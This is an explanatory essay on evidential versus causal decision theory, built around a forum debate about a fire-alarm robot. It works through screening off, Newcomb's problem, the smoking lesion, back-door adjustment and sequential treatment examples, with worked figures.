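# Does an agent that knows its own sensor readings learn anything from its own actions?

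## The robot, the fire alarm and the two decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. In the standard method, the agent calculates each available act's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are versions of this method that use different probabilities. An agent following EDT asks how probable each outcome is given that it performs the act. An agent following CDT asks how probable the act would make each outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The answers usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of a fact it does not cause. For example, people who go to hospital are sicker on average than people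 who stay at home, but going to hospital did not make them sick.

How much an agent learns from its own act depends on what it already knows. A doctor who has just examined a patient and sent them to hospital learns little about the patient's health from hearing that they went. Similarly, an agent that knew enough about what causes its acts would learn nothing from them, and EDT and CDT would rank its options alike. Commenters discussed whether robots know that much, and whether people know too little, under the user twanvl's post *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

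In the post, twanvl argued that EDT can handle causes because its formula uses the probability of an outcome given an act, which an agent may estimate by any method, including a causal model. Several commenters objected that this removes the substance of the dispute, since the two theories differ only in how the agent calculates that probability. The fire alarm came up as an example of why the calculation matters.

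### The exchange

The example came from a critic of EDT. Suppose you have a button that turns a fire alarm on or off. The alarm is unreliable and sometimes rings without a fire or stays silent during one. Finding the alarm already ringing is evidence of a fire, but finding it silent and then switching it on yourself is not. Suppose an EDT system's model of the world has only two variables, "fire", which the system cannot observe, and "alarm", which it can. This model cannot represent why the alarm changed, so the system treats a silence it produced with the button exactly as it would treat a silence that came from the detector.

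A defender of EDT answered that people can, hopefully, tell an alarm they triggered from one they did not. The critic granted this for people but asked the defender to imagine programming a robot to decide in our place, without our intuition. The robot prefers that there be no fire, but it cannot choose to believe that there is none. If it maximises expected utility in the two-node model using P(O|a), the probability of the outcome given the act, it will shut the alarm off to try to make a fire less likely. If it uses P(O|do(a)), the probability of the outcome when something sets the act from outside, it will not make that mistake.

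Some invented figures show the size of the error. Suppose there is a fire on 1 day in 100, and the alarm rings on 95 per cent of days with a fire and 5 per cent of days without. Out of 10,000 days, the alarm rings on 590, of which 95 have a fire, and stays silent on 9,410, of which 5 have a fire. The two-node robot puts the chance of fire at about 1 in 6 if the alarm rings and about 1 in 1,900 if it is silent, so it wrongly treats pressing the button to silence the alarm as a very effective way to prevent fires.

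Nobody in the thread thought that the robot should do this. The example is a small version of the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 objection that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and "commends the ostrich as ...". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Lewis was right about EDT but chose a case that does not prove it, because some rival theories agree with EDT there. The alarm example is useful because the wrong answer is plainly wrong, though the critic conceded that it looks too easy to need a theory. The critic cared about the problem because causal models for medical diagnosis can have hundreds or thousands of nodes. In those models, treating one symptom may change the course of a disorder while treating another may only hide it, and nobody can tell by intuition which is which.

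The defender replied in two short comments. In one, the defender said that a robot would always be able to tell whether it had triggered the alarm, and that "Humans are the ones that are bad at it." The defender added a jab: did you really decide to smoke because EDT is broken, or is that only your justification, while a brain lesion makes you smoke? (The lesion comes from a standard philosophical case, discussed below.) In the other comment, the defender said that once the robot knows its sensor readings, knowing whether it triggers the alarm is "no further evidence for or against a fire".

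### Conditioning and intervening

The disagreement turns on the difference between P(O|a) and P(O|do(a)). The conditional probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

To calculate it, one throws out every case in which B is false and asks what share of the remaining cases have A in them. EDT uses these probabilities directly. Writing U(o) for the utility of outcome o, the evidential expected utility of an act a is

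EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a),

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes.

In ordinary cases this gives sensible results. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who is 90 per cent sure of passing an exam if she studies and 20 per cent sure if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6, so she should study. CDT gives the same answer, because studying itself raises her chance of passing.

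An intervention, written do(a), sets an act to a value from outside and cuts it loose from its usual causes. Let z stand for the values of those causes, i.e., of whatever normally determines whether the act occurs. Then

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, z) · P(z),

while ordinary conditioning works out as

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, z) · P(z | a).

The formulas differ in one term, the probability of the act's causes. The second formula conditions this probability on the act, while the first leaves it unchanged. In the alarm model, the alarm's only cause is the fire, so the chance of fire under do(alarm off) stays at 1 in 100, and the robot gains nothing by pressing the button.

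Put the interventional probability into the sum and the result is CDT in the form that the critic used:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a)).

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, by Schwarz, traces the interventionist form of CDT to a 1994 suggestion by Meek and Glymour, which Pearl and Hitchcock later endorsed. It argues that fixing three problems in this form leads more or less back to the older theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Schwarz's textbook explains the contrast between EDT and CDT without diagrams, using two ways of supposing something. If you suppose that Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, you infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using them, because you know he never did. If you instead ask what would have happened if Germany had succeeded in building them, you imagine Hitler using them. EDT relies on the first kind of supposition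 and CDT on the second. In the alarm example, if the alarm is in fact silent, there is probably no fire, but if you were to silence it, any fire would go on burning.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Two cases dominate the literature on EDT and CDT, and commenters brought both into the thread. The physicist William Newcomb invented the first in 1960, and Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. In Schwarz's version, a transparent box holds £1,000, and you cannot see what is inside a second, blue box. You may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Its predictions for earlier players were almost always right.

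| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose you are 95 per cent confident in the prediction and that utility is proportional to money. Taking only the blue box then has an evidential expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000, or 950,000. Taking both has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 51,000. An agent following EDT therefore takes only the blue box, while one following CDT takes both, because the choice can no longer alter the contents and both boxes together always hold £1,000 more than the blue one alone. Philosophers have disagreed about which choice is right for more than fifty years. Those who favour two boxes point out that a friend who could see inside the blue box would advise taking both, whatever it held. Those who favour one point out that nearly all the earlier players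 who took one box left with £1,000,000.

The other case comes from the history of tobacco. In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people, and tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. A common cause that makes an act and an outcome correlate, although neither causes the other, is called a confounder. The idea was wrong about tobacco, but philosophers kept it as a thought experiment, often with a brain lesion in place of the gene. In the thought experiment, smoking is harmless and the smoker enjoys it. Schwarz gives smoking without cancer a utility of 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. If the chance of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, smoking has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so an agent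 following EDT gives up a harmless pleasure. Under CDT the chance of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is better by exactly 1.

The standard reply from defenders of EDT is the tickle defence. They argue that an agent that notices its own craving already has the bad news, so it learns nothing more from lighting the cigarette. The jab about smoking in the thread challenges this by suggesting that people often cannot tell whether they acted on a craving or an argument.

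Most people side with CDT in the smoking case, but they split on Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem is also harder to describe in terms of interventions, as the thread shows. One commenter drew it as a graph in which the player's algorithm determines both the demon's prediction and the choice of boxes. To explain do(a), the commenter imagined that Professor X, a mind-controller from comic books, takes control of the player after the prediction and can make the player take both boxes with the million still inside. A player acting alone cannot expect to do that. Another commenter asked whether do(a) just means that somebody else decides for you. The reply was that it generally doesn't, and that examples based on Newcomb's problem come out strange. The next attempt at an explanation used the button on the fire alarm.

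### Two different alarms

The critic and the defender were talking about different alarms. In the critic's example, the alarm is an instrument that the robot reads. A detector responds to the fire and makes the alarm ring, though the robot can override it. The ringing is evidence of fire because the detector produced it. In the defender's last comment, sounding the alarm is the robot's own action, taken after consulting its sensors. Fire affects the sensor readings, and the readings affect whether the robot sounds the alarm.

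The critic's alarm model uses a single variable for both what the detector did and what the alarm does after the robot has pressed the button. The remedy is in twanvl's post, where twanvl wrote that a random variable only ever has one value, so rolling a die twice requires two variables. Likewise, the model needs one variable for the alarm before the button is pressed and another for the alarm afterwards. A robot with both can hear the ring, put the chance of fire at 1 in 6, and keep that estimate when it silences the alarm, as long as nothing else about the fire influenced its decision to press the button. The critic knew of a similar repair, adding a node for the button, but preferred a network with a directed arrow from fire to alarm, arguing that one such graph serves for many different interventions and has no spare degrees of freedom.

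That preference has a drawback the critic did not mention. In the two-node graph, the probability of fire under do(alarm off) is 1 in 100, even if the robot has just heard the alarm ring, because the single alarm variable cannot be both ringing and off. The causal robot leaves the alarm alone, but it also loses the warning, and if it must now decide whether to call the fire brigade, it will underestimate the probability of fire by a factor of sixteen. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter noted this limit of the notation: the do operator cannot express what setting a variable to one value would do in cases where it was observed at another. Both robots therefore need a model with more than two nodes. The causal robot must also be given the correct direction for the arrow, because with an arrow from alarm to fire, it too would silence the alarm to prevent fires.

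The critic also remarked earlier in the thread that defenders of EDT tend to assume the decision-maker will know intuitively which correlations apply, and a programmer cannot write that intuition into an algorithm. An arrow in a causal graph at least gives the programmer an explicit place to put the information. On this view, the two-node robot fairly represents how a machine would run EDT. The defender would reply that the robot is just badly built. The two-node example cannot settle their disagreement, because EDT's decision rule does not specify which variables go into the model.

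With the defender's alarm the question is cleaner. To anybody outside, the robot's act is excellent evidence: a neighbour who hears the robot sound the alarm should think of fire. The robot has the readings on which it acted. In the usual terminology, a piece of information X screens off an act from a state of the world when

P(state | act, X) = P(state | X),

that is, when an agent that already has X would not change its estimate of the state on learning of the act. The state here is any fact that the agent cares about and that its act does not cause, such as whether there is a fire. The defender's last comment amounts to saying that X can be the sensor readings. For a robot whose act depends on its readings and on nothing else connected with the fire, a short proof bears this out.

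### Three claims and three kinds of self-knowledge

The defender's two comments contain three claims, supported by quite different kinds of evidence. The claim about evidence, called the screening claim here, is that known sensor readings screen off the act from the state. Newcomb's problem shows that this can hold only under some condition. The player may know everything they have seen and heard, namely two boxes and an explanation of the rules, yet their choice is still strong evidence about what is in the blue box. This is because the demon's prediction depends on the player's brain, and no reading the player receives carries the same information. The screening claim therefore depends on how the act and the state are connected, and on whether the whole connection runs through the readings.

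Opening the blue box would supply the missing reading, but an agent following EDT would pay to keep it shut. Once the agent can see the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it would take both boxes whatever it saw. A demon that predicts as well as before will probably have foreseen this and left the blue box empty, so the agent can expect about £51,000. With the box closed, it can expect £950,000. If the demon threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent hands over £100,000, an agent following EDT would therefore pay. Schwarz credits the observation to Skyrms. So an agent following EDT may prefer not to have a reading, even when the reading would lead EDT and CDT to recommend the same act.

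The word "always" implies the access claim, that a robot has the knowledge screening off requires, but the defender gave no argument for it. A reading screens off nothing unless the robot uses it to calculate probabilities, so a log of every signal the robot receives and every command it issues is not enough. The claim is attractive because engineers can make a robot keep such a log. The critic's robot may have had one too, but the model from which it calculated probabilities had no variable for the button.

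The defender seems to infer from the screening and access claims that EDT goes wrong only for humans, who misjudge what moves them, and not for properly working robots. The defender doesn't say this outright in the comment, but the question to the smoker makes little sense otherwise. For this humans-only claim to hold, the screening and access claims must be true of robots, and people must in practice lack self-knowledge that would have prevented the error. But a smoker who feels the craving and knows what it indicates might have all the self-knowledge the case requires.

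"Knowing what drives one's acts" can mean several things, and the defender switched between them within a few sentences. The comment about sensor readings concerns knowledge of inputs, meaning what reached the agent before it acted. This may well be enough in the fire case, but it does little for the smoker, whose lesion works through a desire. There the agent needs to know its desires, including how strong they are, and the tickle defence relies on this kind of knowledge.

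Knowing one's decision in advance has a different effect. It can leave the connection between act and state in place and only change when the agent learns about the state. A player in Newcomb's problem who is sure of taking one box already expects to find the million. Complete certainty also creates a technical problem for EDT. The definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act, so if the agent is certain not to perform an act, the probabilities conditional on it are undefined and EDT cannot compare that act with the others.

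The defender began with the ability to tell whether one triggered an alarm. This means knowing, after the event, that a noise came from one's own act, which is different from all of the above. A robot with this ability avoids the two-node mistake because it won't take its own silencing of the alarm for a report from the detector. But it may still not know why it pressed the button, which is what the defender asked the smoker.

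## When known sensor readings make the act uninformative

The screening claim is a theorem for any agent whose act A depends only on the sensor reading O and on noise. Noise here means anything else that varies the act and that, among cases with the same reading, has no connection with the state S. A random number generator in the robot's software would count as noise, and so would a loose wire, provided that it is no looser during fires than at other times.

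### The proof

Among the cases in which the agent receives the reading o, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a state s once the agent has performed the act a:

P(s | o, a) = P(a | o, s) · P(s | o) / P(a | o).

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with the reading o performs a when the state is s. The reading and the noise together determine the act, and the noise has the same distribution whatever the state. Adding s to o therefore makes no difference to the probability of the act:

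P(a | o, s) = P(a | o).

Putting this into the first line gives

P(s | o, a) = P(a | o) · P(s | o) / P(a | o),

and P(a | o) cancels, which leaves

P(s | o, a) = P(s | o).

This is the definition of screening off, with the reading in place of X. P(a | o) must be above zero for the conditional probability to be defined.

Dividing the first line by P(s | o) gives a more general result, which holds whether or not the agent meets the condition:

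P(s | o, a) / P(s | o) = P(a | o, s) / P(a | o).

The left side measures how much the act changes the probability of the state, and the right side measures how much the state changes the probability of the act with the reading held fixed. If a fire makes the robot more likely to sound the alarm than the reading alone would, sounding the alarm is evidence of fire. This holds whether the agent is a person or a machine.

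Suppose there is a fire on 1 day in 100, and a heat sensor reads hot on 95 per cent of days with a fire and 2 per cent of days without. The robot sounds the alarm 99 per cent of the time when the sensor reads hot and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. A neighbour who cannot see the sensor should raise their estimate of the chance of fire from 1 per cent to 24.3 per cent if they hear the alarm, and lower it to 0.06 per cent if they don't. The robot, however, has already read the sensor. Out of a million days, the sensor reads hot on 29,300, which divide up as follows.

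| Sensor reads hot | Fire | No fire | Share with a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sounds the alarm | 9,405 | 19,602 | 32.4% |
| Robot stays silent | 95 | 198 | 32.4% |

The robot puts the chance of fire at 32.4 per cent when it reads the sensor, and it has no reason to change that estimate after either act. The neighbour's estimate is lower because a quarter of all alarms sound on days when the sensor did not read hot, and the neighbour cannot tell which alarms those are.

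### Why EDT and CDT then agree

Let Y be the outcome, and let S now cover every fact, apart from the act and the reading, that helps to determine it. An agent following EDT predicts the outcome with

P(y | a, o) = Σ P(y | a, o, s) · P(s | a, o),

while an agent following CDT uses

P(y | do(a), o) = Σ P(y | a, o, s) · P(s | o),

with both sums running over the possible states. As in the earlier formulas, only EDT's line conditions the last term on the act. If the reading screens off the act, this makes no difference, and the lines are equal term by term:

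P(y | a, o) = P(y | do(a), o).

Suppose the robot loses 100 if there is a fire and no alarm, 20 if there is a fire and an alarm, plus 1 for the nuisance whenever it sounds the alarm. After a hot reading, its expected loss is 0.324 × 20 + 1, or about 7.5, if it sounds the alarm and 32.4 if it stays silent, so under both theories it should sound the alarm. When the sensor does not read hot, the chance of fire is about 0.05 per cent, and under both theories it should stay silent.

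This result is a case of the back-door condition, which statisticians use to estimate causal effects from data. A back-door path is a route between an act and an outcome in a causal graph that begins with an arrow pointing into the act. Such a path can make the two correlate even if the act has no effect on the outcome. In the fire example, the path runs from the alarm back to the reading, back to the fire, and then on to the damage. Conditioning on the reading blocks it. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives the general rule that if a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y, then P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | X, Z). Pearl first stated the condition in 1993, according to *Info Intervention* (2019), and it is equivalent to the "ignorability" condition that Rosenbaum and Rubin published in 1983. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic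 Perspective* (2014) derives the rule from conditional independence, again assuming that the relevant probabilities are well defined.

The defender's remark about sensor readings therefore rests on a standard result. In practice, it is hard to show that every common cause has been accounted for. For example, a researcher who compares patients with identical medical charts has to argue that nothing missing from the charts influenced both the treatment and the recovery.

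### Repairing the two-node robot

The two-node robot in the thread under *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* has no separate sensor reading to hold fixed while it considers what to do. If the alarm is ringing and the robot's detector keeps its original figures (95 per cent of days with a fire, 5 per cent of days without), a robot following EDT reaches different estimates depending on which third variable, if any, its programmer adds.

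| Variables in the model | Chance of fire if it lets the alarm ring | Chance of fire if it silences the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, alarm | 16.1% | 0.05% |
| Fire, button, alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Fire, detector, alarm | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With a button node, the robot compares the chance of fire given a press with the chance given no press. If the model treats presses as independent of fires, both are 1 per cent, so the robot no longer silences alarms to prevent fires. But the alarm node now represents the alarm after the choice, so the robot cannot enter the ringing it already hears into the model. It can take the ringing into account only after acting. Since the button reverses the alarm, silence after a press means the detector had been ringing, and the estimate returns to 16.1 per cent.

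Adding a sensor node for the detector solves both problems. This repair follows from twanvl's point about random variables, but it works only if the fire affects the press solely through the detector.

### A leak that the robot does not record

Now suppose a fire can also affect the robot's decision without changing its sensor readings. Heat from a real fire warms the robot's processor, which makes the robot slightly more likely to sound the alarm, and no sensor records the processor's temperature. After a hot reading, the robot now sounds the alarm 99 per cent of the time if there is a fire and 90 per cent of the time if there is not.

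| Sensor reads hot | Fire | No fire | Share with a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sounds the alarm | 9,405 | 17,820 | 34.5% |
| Robot stays silent | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |

Sounding the alarm barely changes the estimate of 32.4 per cent, but staying silent cuts it to a seventh of that, because silence is rare. The robot is only 1.1 times as likely to sound the alarm when there is a fire as when there isn't, but it is ten times as likely to stay silent when there is no fire as when there is one. So even a slight leak can make an uncommon act strong evidence.

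With the same losses as before, a robot that knows these figures and follows EDT expects to lose 4.6 if it stays silent and 7.9 if it sounds the alarm. It therefore stays silent when its sensor reads hot. A robot following CDT keeps the chance of fire at 32.4 per cent, expects to lose 7.5 with the alarm and 32.4 without it, and sounds the alarm. CDT plainly gives the better advice here, since silence does not put out fires. (Defenders of EDT can object that a robot following EDT would not have the habits from which these figures come, an objection that needs its own discussion.)

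If the robot had a thermometer on its processor and conditioned on that reading as well as the heat sensor's, it would block the second path and the theories would agree again. The screening claim thus requires a record of everything through which the state influences the act, including parts of the robot that its designers never thought of as sensors.

### An agent that remembers everything

A designer might hope to close all such leaks by having the agent condition on its complete history. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what EDT and CDT recommend to such an agent. Their agent alternates between acting and receiving percepts, and its history is the full sequence of both. The environment also has a hidden state, which contains information about the agent that the agent cannot access. This state may influence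 both the percepts and the agent's actions.

Everitt and colleagues define two versions of sequential EDT. In the simpler one, the agent predicts its next percept by conditioning on its history and on the action it is considering. They prove that this prediction can differ from the causal one only through the agent's belief about the hidden state, which is P(s | history, action) for EDT and P(s | history) for CDT. The question is therefore still whether O screens off the action from the hidden state, except that O is now the agent's whole history.

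Much AI research avoids the question by assuming what the paper calls dualism. A dualistic agent influences its environment only through its actions, and the environment has no other information about it. This assumption suits a chess program. The defender in the thread similarly assumed that the fire could affect the robot's decision only through its sensors.

The paper's main example of a problem for EDT is a version of the smoking lesion that leaves out smoking, because smoking really does cause cancer. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. An agent is holding a kitten and must decide whether to pet it. Half of agents have the parasite, and 80 per cent of those pet the kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy agents. The utilities match those in the smoking case, and as in that case, EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone and CDT recommends petting it.

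In a sequential version of the example, the agent can first pay a doctor 4 to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't see the doctor, it is certain to meet a kitten when healthy but has only a 20 per cent chance of meeting one when infected. Meeting a kitten therefore lowers the chance of infection from 50 to 16.7 per cent. On the paper's figures, petting the kitten would then raise the chance to 44.4 per cent, and refraining would lower it to 4.8 per cent. The act still gives the agent evidence about the parasite, even though the agent has forgotten nothing, because the parasite changes its behaviour directly and no percept records the change.

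In the other version of sequential EDT, the agent also conditions on its plans. Before any kitten appears, it treats its plan to leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore stays away from the doctor, because it values staying away at about −3.5 and the visit at −4. An agent that conditions only on its next action values staying away at about −4.3, so it makes the visit.

Full records do not determine what CDT recommends either. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models can give every action and percept the same probability but differ in what they assign to the hidden state. EDT gives the same advice in both models, but CDT may not. They write that it is an open question how a modeller should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

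### Readings that create a correlation

Additional readings can even make an uninformative act informative. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, the philosopher Reuben Stern describes a planet where smoking is harmless and each of two genes causes shortness. One gene also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy, who lives there and dislikes smoking, knows that he is short but not which gene he has.

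Suppose that each gene occurs independently in 10 per cent of people, that nothing else causes shortness, and that 80 per cent of people with the smoking gene smoke, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. If Muggsy did not know his height, his probability of having the cancer gene would be 10 per cent whether or not he smoked. Since he knows that he is short, he must have at least one of the genes. If he smokes, the smoking gene probably explains his height, and the chance that he has the cancer gene is about 27 per cent. If he abstains, it is about 80 per cent. Knowing his height therefore gives Muggsy a reason, under EDT, to take up a habit he dislikes, which he would not otherwise have.

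In a causal graph, Muggsy's height is a collider, which is a common effect of two causes. Conditioning on a collider can make its causes correlate. The same could happen to a robot whose sensor reads hot because of either a fire or an electrical fault, if the fault also makes the robot quicker to sound the alarm. After a hot reading, sounding the alarm would be evidence for the fault and against a fire.

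The problem also arises when an agent has information about the effects of its act. In another of Stern's cases, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door if necessary. You learn from an infallible crystal ball that your door will be down tomorrow morning. If you kick it down yourself, the chance that the burglar picked your house is only about 1 in 1,000. Otherwise it is much higher. EDT can therefore recommend kicking down your own door, even if your decision to do so has no connection with the burglar's choice. On behalf of CDT, Stern proposes treating the fallen door as the effect of an outside cause that is independent of both you and the burglar. Stern admits that this breaks with the usual Bayesian practice of conditioning on exactly what one has learned. This problem can arise with a forecast but not with an ordinary sensor reading, which comes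 before the act.

### When a choice counts as an intervention

An agent that cannot list every influence on its act might try to avoid the problem by treating its choice as an intervention. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. They attributed it to the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring that event about. In a causal graph, such an action is an extra cause of the event that nothing else in the graph influences. The standard assumption about these graphs, the causal Markov condition, is that variables are independent unless one causes another, they share a cause, or someone has conditioned on a common effect. The extra cause is therefore no evidence about anything except the event and its effects. An agent can get CDT's advice from EDT's formula by conditioning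 on the intervention instead of the event.

In the leaky robot, heat acts on the processor, before the decision, so both the command and the sound of the alarm are evidence of fire. If the heat instead acted on the siren's wiring, so that commands to the siren succeeded more often during fires, the sound would still be evidence of fire but the command would not. A robot that conditioned on its command would then keep its estimate at 32.4 per cent.

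According to Glymour and Meek, EDT and CDT use the same rule but disagree on the factual question of whether a decision is an intervention. Pearl held that agents should always treat their decisions as interventions. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, replies that this depends on the case. An agent should do so only if it believes that its act has causes outside the model that affect nothing else in the model, and that the intention it forms by deliberating is one of those causes.

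In one of Stern's examples, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it doesn't influence her intention to colour her skin, so she need not worry that doing so is a sign of fatigue. Stern contrasts this with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who errs only when the air pressure fluctuates. The errors have an outside cause, but it is the weather rather than the player's decision, so the player is not intervening. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz makes the related objection that random electromagnetic fluctuations triggering an act can meet the technical definition of an intervention, even though the agent does not control them and they do not respond to its beliefs or desires.

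The fire robot's noise is of this kind. Once the sensor has read hot, the robot's act varies only because of noise, and that noise has no connection with the fire. The screening proof requires nothing more, so the robot's decision can depend entirely on its reading, and thus indirectly on the fire, without being evidence of anything the robot doesn't already know.

An agent may also be unsure whether it is intervening. A simple approach is to average the values the two theories assign to each act, weighting each theory by the agent's confidence that it applies. For the leaky robot, sounding the alarm is then better if the robot is more than about 12 per cent confident that its choice is an intervention. A player facing a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time would need to be about 99.9 per cent confident of this before taking both boxes.

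Stern rejects this average because it includes too many correlations. Suppose Moriah suspects that an obsession with Halloween is causing her intention, and that the same obsession gets children ostracised. She then has some reason to treat her choice as a sign that she will be ostracised, but still no reason to treat it as a sign of fatigue, yet the average includes both correlations. Stern instead has the agent consider each causal structure that might be true, ask what its intention would indicate if that structure were true, and weight the answers by the probability it assigns to each structure.

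Uncertainty about probabilities causes a further difficulty, even if the agent is sure of the causal structure. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines two weather forecasters, one of whom is right. The pessimist gives an 80 per cent chance of rain in New Orleans and the same chance of bad air in Shanghai, and the optimist gives 40 per cent for each. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally starts with a 60 per cent chance of bad air in Shanghai. Rain in New Orleans should raise that to about 67 per cent, because it is evidence that the pessimist is right.

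The same thing can happen to a robot that is unsure of its own habits. Suppose two engineers have inspected it, and it trusts them equally. One reports that after a hot reading there is a fire 60 per cent of the time and the robot sounds the alarm 99 per cent of the time. The other puts these figures at 10 and 50 per cent. Both think fire affects the robot only through the sensor. After a hot reading, the robot puts the chance of fire at 35 per cent. Sounding the alarm raises this to 43 per cent, because it is evidence for the first engineer's report, and staying silent lowers it to 11 per cent.

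Stern shows that the correlation disappears if every hypothesis the agent takes seriously gives its choice the same chance. One way to ensure this is to require that an agent making a genuine choice knows how likely it is to choose each option. Stern also finds a stricter requirement attractive, that every option be equally likely, but does not claim to establish it. A robot that sounds the alarm after 99 per cent of hot readings would fail the stricter requirement but could meet the weaker one if it knew that figure, which it could not learn from a log of its sensor readings alone.

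## Records of what other agents did

A robot can know exactly what its sensors read and still not know what effect its alarm has. The proof of the screening claim took P(y | a, o), the probability of each outcome given the act and the reading, as given. Agents usually have to estimate this probability from experience, and much of that experience comes from other agents, who acted on their own information. For example, a new doctor may know everything about her patient but learn what a drug does from the charts of other doctors' patients, which may leave out why those doctors chose the treatment.

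### Treated patients who die more often

Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, put this problem to defenders of EDT in another LessWrong discussion. Shpitser's example was HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy), a combination of HIV drugs. Doctors give it mostly to people who are already very ill, so treated patients die more often than untreated ones, even though the treatment helps. Shpitser asked what a doctor who only wants to prevent deaths should do according to EDT.

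Here are some invented figures for 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |

P(death | drug) is 33 per cent and P(death | no drug) is 20 per cent, so a doctor who puts these figures into EDT's formula will withhold the drug. To find P(death | do(drug)), one weights each row by that kind of patient's share of all patients, which is half. The death rate is then 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5, or 22.5 per cent, with the drug and 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10, or 35 per cent, without it. Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore save one patient in eight.

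Measuring the symptoms closes the gap if the earlier doctors chose by severity alone and the charts record it. Within each row, treated and untreated patients then differ only in the drug, and EDT and CDT both use the row's figures. This is the back-door condition again, applied to someone else's act. But if the charts omit severity, examining the patient doesn't help the new doctor, who knows that the patient is very ill but has no row to look up. And if earlier doctors also responded to something nobody wrote down, such as how gaunt a patient looked, even the rows can mislead. Learning systems trained on experts' records have the same problem.

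### Treatment in two rounds

Shpitser's full example is harder. In the first round, patients receive HAART at random. Later, a doctor measures each patient's vital signs and follows a known policy to decide who gets it in the second round. A patient's underlying health affects both the vital signs and survival, but nobody records it. Shpitser allowed the agent unlimited records of everything else.

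Suppose half the patients are frail and half are robust. Without treatment, 50 per cent of the frail and 10 per cent of the robust die. One round of the drug cuts these figures to 45 and 7.5 per cent, and two rounds cut them to 40 and 5 per cent. Treatment in the first round also reduces the share of patients with poor vital signs, from all to half of the frail and from half to none of the robust. In the second round, the doctor treats 80 per cent of patients with poor signs and 20 per cent of the rest.

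If every patient were treated twice, 22.5 per cent would die, compared with 30 per cent if nobody were treated. In the records, though, 30 per cent of the patients treated twice died, compared with 21 per cent of those never treated. Splitting the patients by vital signs does not correct this discrepancy.

| Vital signs | Share of patients after early treatment | Deaths if treated twice | Share of patients without early treatment | Deaths if never treated |
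|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 25% | 40% | 75% | 36.7% |
| Good | 75% | 16.7% | 25% | 10% |

The drug looks harmful in both rows, even though it helps every patient. Somebody who still has poor signs after treatment must be frail, whereas an untreated patient with poor signs may be robust. Vital signs are a collider here, like Muggsy's height. The remedy is to weight each row by how common it is after the early decision in question:

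P(death | do(early, late)) = Σ P(death | early, signs, late) · P(signs | early),

with the sum running over poor and good signs. This gives 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 16.7, or 22.5 per cent, for treating twice and 30 per cent for never treating. Epidemiologists call it the g-formula. Since it never mentions underlying health, defenders of EDT cannot excuse a wrong answer by asking to see the hidden variable.

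One defender replied by considering what an EDT agent would do at each decision. By the second round, the agent has seen each patient's vital signs and whether they were treated in the first. The recorded doctors based their second-round choices on nothing else, so conditioning gives the causal effect of treatment. In the figures above, second-round treatment lowers the death rate in every group. In the first round, nothing about the patients influenced who got the drug. An agent that expects to treat everyone later therefore expects 22.5 per cent to die if it also treats now and 26.3 per cent if it waits, so it treats in both rounds.

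The calculation is correct, but it replaces the doctors' policy with the agent's own and keeps the other probabilities from the records. The records do not show that those probabilities would stay the same under a new policy. Shpitser objected that EDT is not entitled to assume they would, because that is a causal assumption.

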